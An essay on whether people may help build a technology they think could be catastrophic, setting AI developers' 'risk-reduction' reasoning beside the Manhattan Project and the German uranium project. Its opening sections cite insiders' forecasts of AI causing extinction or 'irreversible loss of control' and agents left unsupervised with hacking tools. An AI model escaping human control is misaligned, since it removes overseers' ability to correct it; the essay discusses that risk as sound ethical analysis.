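# The ethics of building a technology its makers think could be catastrophic

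## The question and the argument for taking part

Some people help build a technology that they believe could cause a disaster, and defend their work by arguing that the disaster is less likely if they take part. The ethical question is whether that defence can succeed, and what blame people deserve if they rely on it. Physicists faced this problem over nuclear weapons, virologists faced it over experiments that make flu viruses spread more easily, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers face it now.

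In September 2026 the AI version became a public dispute. Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026). Two researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, then publicly agreed with him, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

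### What the builders say about the risk

Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. He posted his reply the day after Coxon resigned, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes it. He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every domain.

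The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in late 2025 because he thought he might do the most good there. Shortly before he started, he wrote that he saw a "significant (read: double-digit)" chance of the technology "destroying the entire future of the human species". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A commentary that NDTV carried gives his figure as 10 to 25%.

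Some of their peers give higher estimates, two of which appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same week, gave no number but wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

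In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability and does not explain why its signatories should keep building AI.

### What the numbers are worth

These estimates describe different events. Hubinger's is about the death of every human within ten years, while Amodei's "really, really badly" could include outcomes that most people survive. The difference is large, because even a catastrophe that killed billions would fall short of extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point and adds that anyone predicting extinction must also explain how the survivors would die. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks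 from AI*, thought a much smaller disaster more likely than not, giving a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The insiders' warnings also concern systems that do not exist yet. Coxon and Hubinger both say that current models do not pose an extinction threat, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

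The broadest evidence comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in Hungarian. About half of respondents gave 10% or more, and about a quarter gave 25% or more. In the 2023 round, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which also gives the question's wording. The median doubled while the mean hardly moved. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion may be enough to move the median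 from one to the next.

Only a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey replied. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because the survey drew its names from venues where those companies now publish less. The results are therefore better evidence of what AI researchers in general think than of what the people building the technology think.

All of these figures are personal judgments, because there are no past cases of a species building something smarter than itself from which to calculate how often it ends badly. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", but that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". Axios adds that inside an AI company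 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas hardly anyone would board a plane at those odds. The numbers matter to the ethics mainly as evidence of what people believe, since someone who says "more than 10%" may be badly wrong about the risk but can't later claim to have been unaware of it.

Many informed people think the estimates are far too high. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published figures from 99.9% down to under 0.01%, the last from Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in the field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* blamed the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey on how it framed its question. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the feared systems are ordinary programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next action and then carry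 it out. He thinks the abilities of language models are too uneven for such programs, on their own, to become superintelligent. He does expect serious harm from the versions that companies equip with hacking tools and leave unsupervised for days. Newport and Hubinger are partly discussing different systems, since Newport reasons from the limits of present ones and Hubinger is guessing about their successors.

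If the sceptics are right, the builders are not endangering humanity, but they also cannot defend their work by saying it makes a catastrophe less likely. That defence applies only if the risk is high enough to be worth lowering, and the higher the risk, the more responsibility builders bear for adding to it.

### The argument in four premises

Builders give several reasons for carrying on, and only some of them belong here. The commentary in NDTV sorts them into three. One is that the benefits, such as an end to poverty and disease, outweigh the danger. That is a claim about a trade, and it would stand even if a builder's participation made disaster more likely. Another is that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it. The last is the race: someone else will get there anyway, so a responsible company had better arrive first. The second and third both support what may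 be called the risk-reduction argument, the claim that one may help to build a dangerous technology because one's taking part lowers the total chance of disaster. It is an argument that people put to themselves, so the first person suits it:

1. The technology will come whether or not I take part.
2. It matters who builds it, because some builders would run a smaller risk than others.
3. My taking part lowers the total chance of disaster.
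4. One may do what lowers the total chance of disaster.

Therefore I may take part.

Anthropic has used the first two premises itself. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks of its models, arguing that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate and make the industry less safe, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Explains Why AI Is Bigger Threat Than Nukes* (2026). Coxon described the same reasoning less sympathetically, saying that his former colleagues trust no one else to act responsibly and so believe "they must do it themselves, despite the risk".

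Premise 1 is weaker than it looks. "It will come anyway" may mean that the technology will come eventually or that it will come just as soon, and a newcomer who speeds up the race makes the second reading false even if the first is true. The reasoning is also circular when several companies share it, because each cites its rivals as proof that abstaining would be futile while its rivals cite it. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with staff of the AI companies, says Irving thinks that companies overestimate how far they are stuck in a pure coordination problem and that they could simply stop.

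Premise 2 is surely true in general, but problems arise when a company applies it to itself. Each company distrusts its rivals' judgment, yet at most one of them can be the most careful.

Premise 3 does not follow from the first two. A careful builder may still raise the total danger, for instance by spurring on its rivals or by training people who then leave to work for them. The premise compares the actual world with one in which the builder stayed out, which nobody can observe. Some insiders treat the premise as a condition they must meet. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high. He told the non-profit Palisade Research that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the danger. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are over-represented, so his view may not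 be typical of people who build AI.

The fourth premise is the moral one, and consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, will readily accept it. Many others hold that the duty not to cause harm is stricter than the duty to prevent it, based on the distinction between doing and allowing. Most people would say that a man may not poison one well even if that stopped his neighbours from poisoning two. But a flat ban on adding to anyone's danger can't be right, since it would forbid driving a car.

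### An invented example

An example with made-up numbers shows where the premises diverge. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to found an AI company. If she doesn't, the chance of disaster is 20%, all of it from other builders. If she does, the chance falls to 18%. Of those 18 points, 5 come from her own system and 13 from other builders, whose share is lower because they have copied her safety methods or lost customers to her.

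| | Through others | Through her own system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays out | 20 points | 0 points | 20% |
| She takes part | 13 points | 5 points | 18% |

The total falls by 2 points, while the risk that she herself causes rises from 0 to 5. Both statements describe the same choice.

The argument for taking part is strongest if the disaster is extinction. Everyone alive is then at risk whether or not she takes part, and her taking part cuts each person's chance of dying in the disaster from 20% to 18%. Nobody's prospects are worse, so it is hard to say who has grounds for complaint. In a world of eight billion people, a reduction of 2 percentage points means 160 million fewer expected deaths.

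Against that, the 5 percentage points of risk from her own system amount to 400 million expected deaths. If the disaster does happen, there is a 5 in 18 chance, or about 28%, that her system caused it. She could not then excuse herself by saying that somebody else might have caused it anyway, because in some of those cases nobody else would have. She would also have risked people's lives without their permission.

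The example also shows how sensitive the argument is to premise 3. Let *r* be the number of points by which her presence lowers the risk from others, and *s* the number of points her own system adds. The total risk falls only if *r* is greater than *s*. In the example, *r* is 7 and *s* is 5. If *r* is really 4, others still carry 16 points, and she has raised the total from 20% to 21% while believing she lowered it. That takes an error of only three points, and real insiders give estimates as imprecise as "more than 10%" or "10 to 25%". One can sometimes know the direction of a change without knowing the level, as a driver can see that a seat belt helps without consulting accident statistics. The two sides disagree about whether the effect of a new AI company is similarly clear.

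The 20% figure assumes that she does nothing else with her time if she stays out. If she could instead lower the total risk to 17% by doing safety research at a university or pressing governments for a binding slowdown, then taking part would be better than doing nothing but not her best option. Premise 4 as it stands would still permit taking part.

### Complicity and abstention

Abstention means refusing to take part in building the technology, or ceasing to take part. An abstainer can still work against the danger in other ways. Complicity means sharing moral responsibility for a wrong or harm by contributing to what others do. The founder in the example is directly responsible for her 5 points of risk. An engineer she hires may barely change the odds, and the system belongs to the company, so any blame the engineer bears is as an accomplice. The founder may also be an accomplice in some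 of the 13 points that come through others, if her rivals build on methods she published. An abstainer causes none of the risk, but may have to explain why she left the total risk at 20% when she could have lowered it to 18%.

Nine cases test the argument and the blame that may come with acting on it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, tests whether a reason for joining still holds once the danger behind it has passed. The German uranium project of the same war raises moral luck, which is when praise or blame depends on outcomes the agent did not control. The possibility that the first bomb could ignite the atmosphere raises the issue of recklessness, which means consciously taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk of harm. The American hydrogen bomb tests replaceability, the claim that someone else would do the work if you did not. The Soviet hydrogen bomb, whose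 tests killed people, raises the problem of dirty hands, the idea that an act can be the right choice overall and still leave the agent guilty of a wrong. Research that makes flu viruses more transmissible tests the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect may be permissible even when aiming at the same harm would not be. Work inside an AI company is the hardest case for complicity. Resignation in protest shows what abstention can achieve and what it gives up. Insiders' money and status raise the problem of conflict of interest, a personal stake that may distort a judgment others trust them to make. The people best placed to estimate *r* and *s* often own shares in the company.

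## Joining, staying in and leaving the Manhattan Project

The United States ran the Manhattan Project during the Second World War with British help, and many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, the project's leaders knew that Germany was not close to having one. Almost everyone kept working on the project. Although Japan had never been the reason for building the bombs, the United States dropped two on it in August 1945.

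### Fear of a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best nuclear physicists. Many scientists on the Allied side thought it might have a two-year lead, according to the Nuclear Museum. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had largely written (Einstein and Szilard, 1939, *Einstein-Szilard Letter*). They told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium was almost certainly near and that a bomb was conceivable, though much less certain. Their evidence about Germany was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. They asked for research money, a supply of ore and a go-between whom Roosevelt trusted, who might serve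 unofficially, but they did not explicitly ask for a bomb. Roosevelt did not receive the letter until October (Library of Congress, 2020).

Two refugee physicists in Britain made the case for building an atomic bomb in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940). They explained how a bomb could work and warned that it would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. They still wanted Britain to build one, because no shelter could protect people from a German bomb and "the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They had no evidence that Germany was building one and thought it quite possible that nobody there had had the idea, but they argued that if Britain waited until it knew, it would be too late to start.

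That is a good argument for a precaution, but only while the danger lasts. It also relied on estimates that were far too low. Frisch and Peierls thought that about a pound of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb and that separating it might take only months. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. This difficulty made it less likely that Germany, which was fighting on several fronts, would build a bomb.

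Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, reached the same rationale on his own. He recalled in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* that the idea of a bomb occurred to him in February 1939 and that he tried to push it out of his mind, because he did not think scientists should make weapons of mass destruction. That August he went home to Poland and asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, what to do. According to Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons*, Wertenstein said he would never do such work himself but would not advise Rotblat either way. War broke out two days after Rotblat got back to Liverpool. Germany overran Poland within weeks, and Rotblat started work on the bomb.

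Rotblat meant the bomb purely as a deterrent. In a passage quoted in Miller's *leaving manhatten project* (2005), he says that he never envisaged using it, "not even against the Germans". This is a nearly pure form of the risk-reduction argument. He thought that Germany would build the bomb anyway, that a German monopoly would be far worse than a stand-off, and that his own work would make a stand-off possible. He later decided that the last step was wrong. He wrote that deterrence would not have worked on Hitler, who would probably have ordered London's destruction from his bunker whatever the consequences for Germany.

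Some scientists who feared Germany thought there were better ways to fight it than building the bomb. Isidor Rabi turned down the post of associate director at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and kept working on radar, partly because he thought the Allies could lose the war for lack of it.

### When the reason lapsed

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent an intelligence mission called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out how far the Germans had got toward building a bomb. In November 1944 a team under its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, entered Strasbourg, where Germany had installed several leading scientists at the university, and found a large store of papers, according to HistoryNet. Goudsmit concluded that the Germans did not have a bomb and were unlikely to get one soon, according to the Nuclear Museum. The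 Germans had decided two years earlier that a bomb was unlikely to succeed.

Few of the scientists at Los Alamos heard about these findings promptly. In a comment on Alex Wellerstein's blog post *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), the historian Stan Norris writes that the findings finally convinced Groves around the end of November, and that Groves then tried to limit who knew so that the scientists would keep working. Since Groves controlled the evidence, a scientist who had joined because of Germany could not easily tell that this reason no longer applied.

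In his 1947 memoir *Alsos*, Goudsmit recalls telling an army officer that, since the Germans had no bomb, the Americans would not need to use theirs. The officer replied that if the Americans had such a weapon, they would use it.

### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos early in 1944 and at first lodged with James Chadwick, the head of the British mission. Forty years later, in an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (extracted in *Rotblat Account*), he recalled that Groves came to dinner one evening in March 1944 and said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and Rotblat felt that he was betraying an ally. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who came to his room in the mornings to hear the BBC news, added to his unease by talking about a coming arms race between East and West.

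The size of the American effort also made him doubt that Germany could match it, but he stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut. Late in 1944 Chadwick told him that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he asked to go home. In the terms of the invented founder's choice, the risk from others that his work offset (*r*) had fallen to almost nothing, while the danger that the American bomb itself would add (*s*) was as large as before.

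When Chadwick relayed Rotblat's request to leave, the head of security at Los Alamos produced a thick file of supposed evidence that Rotblat was a spy who planned to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had in fact been meeting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against the rules, for what he called a purely altruistic purpose. The agents had invented conversations, and Rotblat could show that these were impossible on the dates given. The security chief conceded that the file was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. According to The New York Review of Books, officials threatened to arrest him if he did. The cover story was that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve. A box holding all his research notes and letters had disappeared on the train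 to New York, and he never got it back.

Rotblat says the most common reason colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and would debate the use of the bomb after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers if they said so. Rotblat says that all of these scientists belonged to a minority with a social conscience, and that most were content to let others decide what happened to their work. He was recalling conversations, some of them held long afterwards, and had an interest in contrasting his colleagues with himself.

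### What historians question

*Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) is the source of the familiar story that one scientist left the Manhattan Project on principle. Rotblat warns at the start of the essay that he has left out the personal elements, but says this "does not mean that they are unimportant".

Wellerstein, who heard Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown speak, reports that Brown argued the British were also pushing Rotblat out. In December 1944 Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists on the project who wanted to visit their former chief in Paris, a known communist. Chadwick could simplify his own position by removing people who were not British, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025), Brown calls the circumstances "far more complicated than the moralistic account" Rotblat gave, "but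 no less noble". A 2013 abstract, *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive*, reports that papers in Rotblat's archive contradict parts of what he wrote.

The dates are uncertain too. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, Rotblat insisted that Chadwick told him about Germany in October 1944. The interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, objected that Alsos did not yet have its evidence then. Rotblat replied that Chadwick saw intelligence earlier than most people, which is plausible, since British analysts had doubted for some time that Germany was making a large effort. OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US government account, puts the conversation in November.

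Groves's remark also varies between accounts. He describes the "real purpose" of the bomb in the essay and its "whole purpose" in OSTI's account, but only one purpose among others in the 1989 interview. This weaker version would be much less surprising from an American general in 1944. In any case, Rotblat kept working for about eight months after hearing the remark, so the news about Germany better explains why he left.

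He also stayed in nuclear physics for a time. Back in Liverpool, he took charge of the department and collated data that British scientists had brought home from the project. According to Wellerstein, he also taught people he knew would work on Britain's own bomb. In the months after Hiroshima, according to Brown, he decided to campaign against nuclear weapons and move into medical physics.

None of this affects the reasoning in the essay. A man who joins only to counter a German bomb needs a new reason to stay if there is no German bomb, whatever his citizenship. The doubts matter more as evidence about how people behave. If Chadwick had his own reasons for wanting Rotblat gone, even the project's best-known resignation is not a clear case of somebody leaving because his original reason no longer applied.

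### Dissent from those who stayed

Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, later testified that his staff never worked harder than between Germany's surrender in May 1945 and the use of the bomb. Most of the organised dissent came from Chicago, where the project's Metallurgical Laboratory had largely finished its part and people had time to think.

In June a committee there under James Franck, a German Nobel laureate, sent the government what became known as the Franck Report. Szilard was one of its seven members. They argued that the United States could not keep the bomb secret for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any agreement to control such weapons. They proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries. Their case was mainly about an arms race, and they said little about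 Japanese civilians.

Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, so he left it with an aide. Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the Chicago work, attached a note objecting that Franck's group had ignored the lives that using the bomb might save, and that unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning about the next one. Days later a panel of four scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, advised that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

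Szilard then tried a petition to President Truman. The final version, dated 17 July, the day after the first bomb test, carried 70 signatures including his own. The signatories asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms he would impose on Japan and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibility before deciding. The petition went through the army, where Groves held it until 1 August, when Truman was still abroad. Szilard had done as much as anyone to start the American work, but there is no evidence that Truman ever saw his petition. Groves was also building a case against Szilard. On 4 July, in a letter reproduced as *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*, he wrote to Szilard's former head of laboratory at Oxford that Szilard had not "evidenced wholehearted cooperation in the maintenance of security".

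Meanwhile Compton had asked Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, to find out what its scientists thought. On 12 July Daniels polled 150 of them.

| What should the United States do with the bomb? | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
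| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular answer, a "military demonstration in Japan", is also the least clear. It might mean bombing a naval base, or bombing a city and then pausing. The top two rows total 61% for dropping a bomb on Japan in some form, and the bottom four total 85% for something short of immediate full use. Compton forwarded the results to Groves's deputy and said that he too preferred the military demonstration. The order to bomb went out the next day and did not include a demonstration.

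### The case for staying, and for using the bomb

Some who stayed had better reasons than curiosity or career. Robert Wilson, who led the group in which Rotblat worked, called a meeting at Los Alamos before the end of the war to discuss what the bomb would do to civilisation. By Wilson's later account, Oppenheimer persuaded him that the work should go on because the countries founding the United Nations had to know that such a weapon was possible. Oppenheimer argued that nobody could plan for the bomb if the army finished it in secret after the war. This is also a risk-reduction argument, but the danger is now a future war fought in ignorance rather than a German bomb.

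Supporters of using the bomb argued that it would save lives. An invasion of Japan was due to begin in November 1945, and in 1947 Stimson wrote that he had expected it to cause over a million American casualties. Many historians find that figure hard to reconcile with wartime planning papers, some of which give much lower estimates. Even so, a longer war would have killed a great many people besides American soldiers. One night of fire-bombing in Tokyo in March 1945 had killed around 100,000 people, and Japan's war in China and South-East Asia was still killing civilians every week. A demonstration of the bomb might fail, and the United States had very few bombs to spare for one.

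But Truman had options besides the bomb and an invasion. He could have told the Japanese they might keep their emperor, or waited to see what the Soviet declaration of war would do. Estimates of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Fifty years later, a veteran of the project wrote in Times Higher Education (*Menacing monster with 70,000 heads*) that he and his colleagues had believed they needed the bomb "so that it would not be used", and that they were wrong.

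Circumstances change, so people who find a new reason just as the old one runs out are not necessarily making excuses. In 1941 nobody could have justified a vast bomb programme by its use against Japan years later, but in 1945 the programme existed and the war was still on. A fairer test than timing is whether the new reason would persuade someone who had not already spent three years on the work. The argument about saving lives might pass that test, but "We have come this far and want to see if it works" does not.

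### Dirty hands

The people who built the bomb may have done something wrong even if they made the right choice. The American philosopher Michael Walzer gave the best-known argument that this is possible in his 1973 article "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands". He took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a communist leader says that his hands are dirty right up to the elbows and asks whether anyone can govern innocently.

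Walzer's main example is a politician who comes to power promising to end a colonial war. His men capture a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the capital, set to go off within a day. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but he orders it to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thinks the politician may be right to do so but is still guilty, because the rule against torture still applies even when it is overridden, and the rebel leader has been wronged.

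Walzer's politician cannot honestly give either of the two usual answers to an accusation, an excuse or a justification. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but says he was not fully to blame, while someone who offers a justification denies that he did anything wrong. The politician chose freely and would choose the same again, and he owes something for it. Walzer adds that we should want leaders who feel this, because a leader who felt nothing would break the rule too easily the next time.

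Oppenheimer seems to fit Walzer's description. In a 1947 lecture at MIT, he said that "the physicists have known sin; and this is a knowledge which they cannot lose". In Japan in 1960, he told reporters that he did not regret his part in the technical success of the bomb, though he did not deny feeling bad about it. If he thought he had acted rightly and still spoke of sin, he was either confused or in the position Walzer describes. Some of his colleagues suspected vanity. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann's remark that some people profess guilt to claim credit for the sin.

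Wilson felt ordinary regret because he thought he had made the wrong choice. In the 1981 documentary *The Day After Trinity*, he said he would like to think that he would have walked away when Germany was defeated, and that he could not understand why he had not. Einstein's regret was more qualified. He called the letter to Roosevelt "the greatest mistake" of his life, according to Hypertextbook's *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997), but he told the chemist Linus Pauling that the danger of a German bomb had been some justification for it.

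The idea of dirty hands applies only where the act was right overall, so it covers less of this history than it seems to. Building the bomb while Germany might have been ahead is a plausible case. Using it on cities in 1945 is a much weaker one, and Walzer himself did not accept it. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he argued that Japan by then posed no threat grave enough to excuse killing civilians, and that the United States should have tried to negotiate. If he is right, the decision to bomb Hiroshima was simply wrong, and the idea of dirty hands does not apply to the people who made it.

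Many philosophers reject the idea that a person can do wrong by doing what he ought to do. It is strange to tell someone he must do something and then blame him for doing it. Kai Nielsen argued in the 1990s that someone who faces only bad options and picks the least bad has done what he ought to do, and nothing wrong. He may well feel anguish, and we might think less of him if he didn't, but he isn't guilty just because he feels guilty.

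This reply is strong on guilt but weaker on what the person owes afterwards. Joel Feinberg described a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Nearly everyone agrees that the hiker did nothing wrong but must pay for the furniture. A justified act can still leave a debt, because the person who suffered the loss did not choose it. For the same reason, the survivors of Hiroshima could say they were owed something even if an American proved beyond doubt that the bomb had saved lives overall.

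### What an AI developer would owe

An AI developer who accepts the risk-reduction argument believes that building is right and that his system may kill people who never agreed to the risk. On Walzer's view, he has dirty hands if both beliefs are true, although the wrong so far is exposing people to danger, since the disaster has not happened.

Walzer's view would certainly require AI developers to admit that they are adding to a danger other people did not accept, and that those people have grounds for complaint even if the developers are right. Hubinger's estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone is above 10% is a forecast, not an admission of this kind. Oppenheimer could wait two years to speak of sin, but a developer who fears extinction has to speak beforehand, because there may be nobody to speak to afterwards. *Pure science, no apologies*, a Times Higher Education review of a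 bomb scientist's memoir, argues that anyone who chooses to tell his story in public must include his motives. That seems a modest demand to make of companies that publish so much about their own caution. But von Neumann's joke applies here too, since a confession requires little sacrifice and can make the speaker look both powerful and conscientious.

Repair is harder, because an extinction would leave nobody to compensate. A developer could insure against a smaller disaster or set money aside while he still has it. For the worst outcomes, he must meet any obligation beforehand, chiefly by working to reduce the danger and to give the people exposed to it some say. In practice that means supporting binding rules that would apply to his own company, including rules that could stop it. Feinberg's example of the hiker suggests that a developer owes this much even if Nielsen is right that he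 has no guilt.

Walzer thought a penalty should follow too, but admitted he did not know who could impose it. His model was Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, whose heroes kill for a cause they think right and accept execution as their punishment. He worried that politicians who break moral rules for reasons of state usually go unpunished. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is probably giving up the rewards, since someone who calls his work a terrible necessity should not also expect to get rich from it.

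One objection is that penalties would drive out scrupulous people and leave the field to those who feel no guilt, which would raise the total risk. This is a serious problem for any penalty that depends on confessing, but less so for legal liability, which would fall on every developer whether or not he felt guilty. Nielsen would say that punishing people for building makes no sense if building is the best choice, and he seems right about that. But even without guilt, there can be a case for giving up the rewards, both because of the debt and because a man who gains nothing from a choice is easier to believe when he says it was necessary.

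None of these payments would make it acceptable to continue once the reason for building had lapsed. The Manhattan Project's reason was the German bomb programme, and the papers captured at Strasbourg could show whether that reason still held. AI developers cite several rivals, and new ones can always appear, so their reason may never end as clearly. A developer who says he builds only because of the race could at least write down in advance what would persuade him that it was over, and arrange for someone other than his employer to tell him if that happens.

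## The German uranium project and moral luck

Manhattan Project scientists raced to build an atomic bomb because they feared that German scientists would build one first. The Germans, who worked for Hitler's state, never came close and killed nobody with uranium. The Manhattan Project's bombs killed more than 100,000 people. If blame depends on results, the German scientists are less to blame than their Manhattan Project counterparts, which few people can accept. Philosophers call this problem moral luck. It matters for AI because a developer who takes a terrible risk may also happen to cause no harm.

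### The project and the decision of 1942

In April 1939 the physicist Abraham Esau, of the government's Reich Research Council, gathered a group of scientists to explore nuclear fission as a source of energy. The group became known as the Uranium Club. The same month Paul Harteck, a chemist in Hamburg, wrote to the army about fission's military uses. The army took over the work when war broke out. According to the historian Mark Walker, a few dozen scientists experimented over the next two years with model reactors and with ways of separating uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can fuel a bomb. Their leading theorist was Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate and a founder of quantum mechanics. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger physicist, assisted him.

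In late 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union stalling, the army decided that uranium could not affect the outcome of the war and handed the project back to the Research Council. The scientists still wanted money and to avoid being sent to the front. In a talk to political leaders, Heisenberg described uranium-235 and plutonium as explosives "of utterly unimaginable effect". He did not promise a bomb in time for the war, but he argued that Germany had to continue because the Americans were probably working on one.

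In June 1942 the researchers told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources they had. Speer supported further research but did not order an industrial programme, and the researchers never got a reactor to work. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the whole wartime nuclear budget at about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket.

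### Farm Hall

From July 1945 to January 1946 the Allies held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house with microphones in the walls. The *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, published by German History in Documents and Images, records what they said on the night of the Hiroshima bombing. Otto Hahn, one of the chemists who had discovered fission, heard the news first and said he felt personally responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths. Heisenberg did not believe the news until the nine o'clock bulletin. The men then began to argue about why Germany had no bomb.

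Weizsäcker said that the physicists had not wanted to build a bomb, "on principle", and that they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win. Hahn replied that he did not believe that, but was thankful they had not succeeded. Erich Bagge, one of the younger men, later told a colleague that Weizsäcker's claim was absurd, because it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of everyone. Heisenberg gave a less flattering explanation, that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had "the moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. He added that at the bottom of his heart he had been glad to be working on a reactor and not a bomb.

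Weizsäcker gave other explanations the same evening. He said that the work had been going too slowly, that with an earlier start they might have had a bomb by the winter of 1944–45, and that the Allies would have smashed the factories. The next day he predicted that history would credit Germany under Hitler with a workable reactor, and the Americans and British with "this ghastly weapon of war". In fact, the Americans had started up a reactor in Chicago in December 1942.

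In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), Walker treats these conversations as the origin of a legend. The conversations are still better evidence than most memoirs, because the men seem not to have known about the microphones. But the men were prisoners who would soon have to explain themselves to other Germans and to colleagues abroad. Walther Gerlach, who had run the project at the end of the war, warned Hahn that the Germans must not say in front of the English officers that they should have tried harder.

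### Held back, failed or never tried

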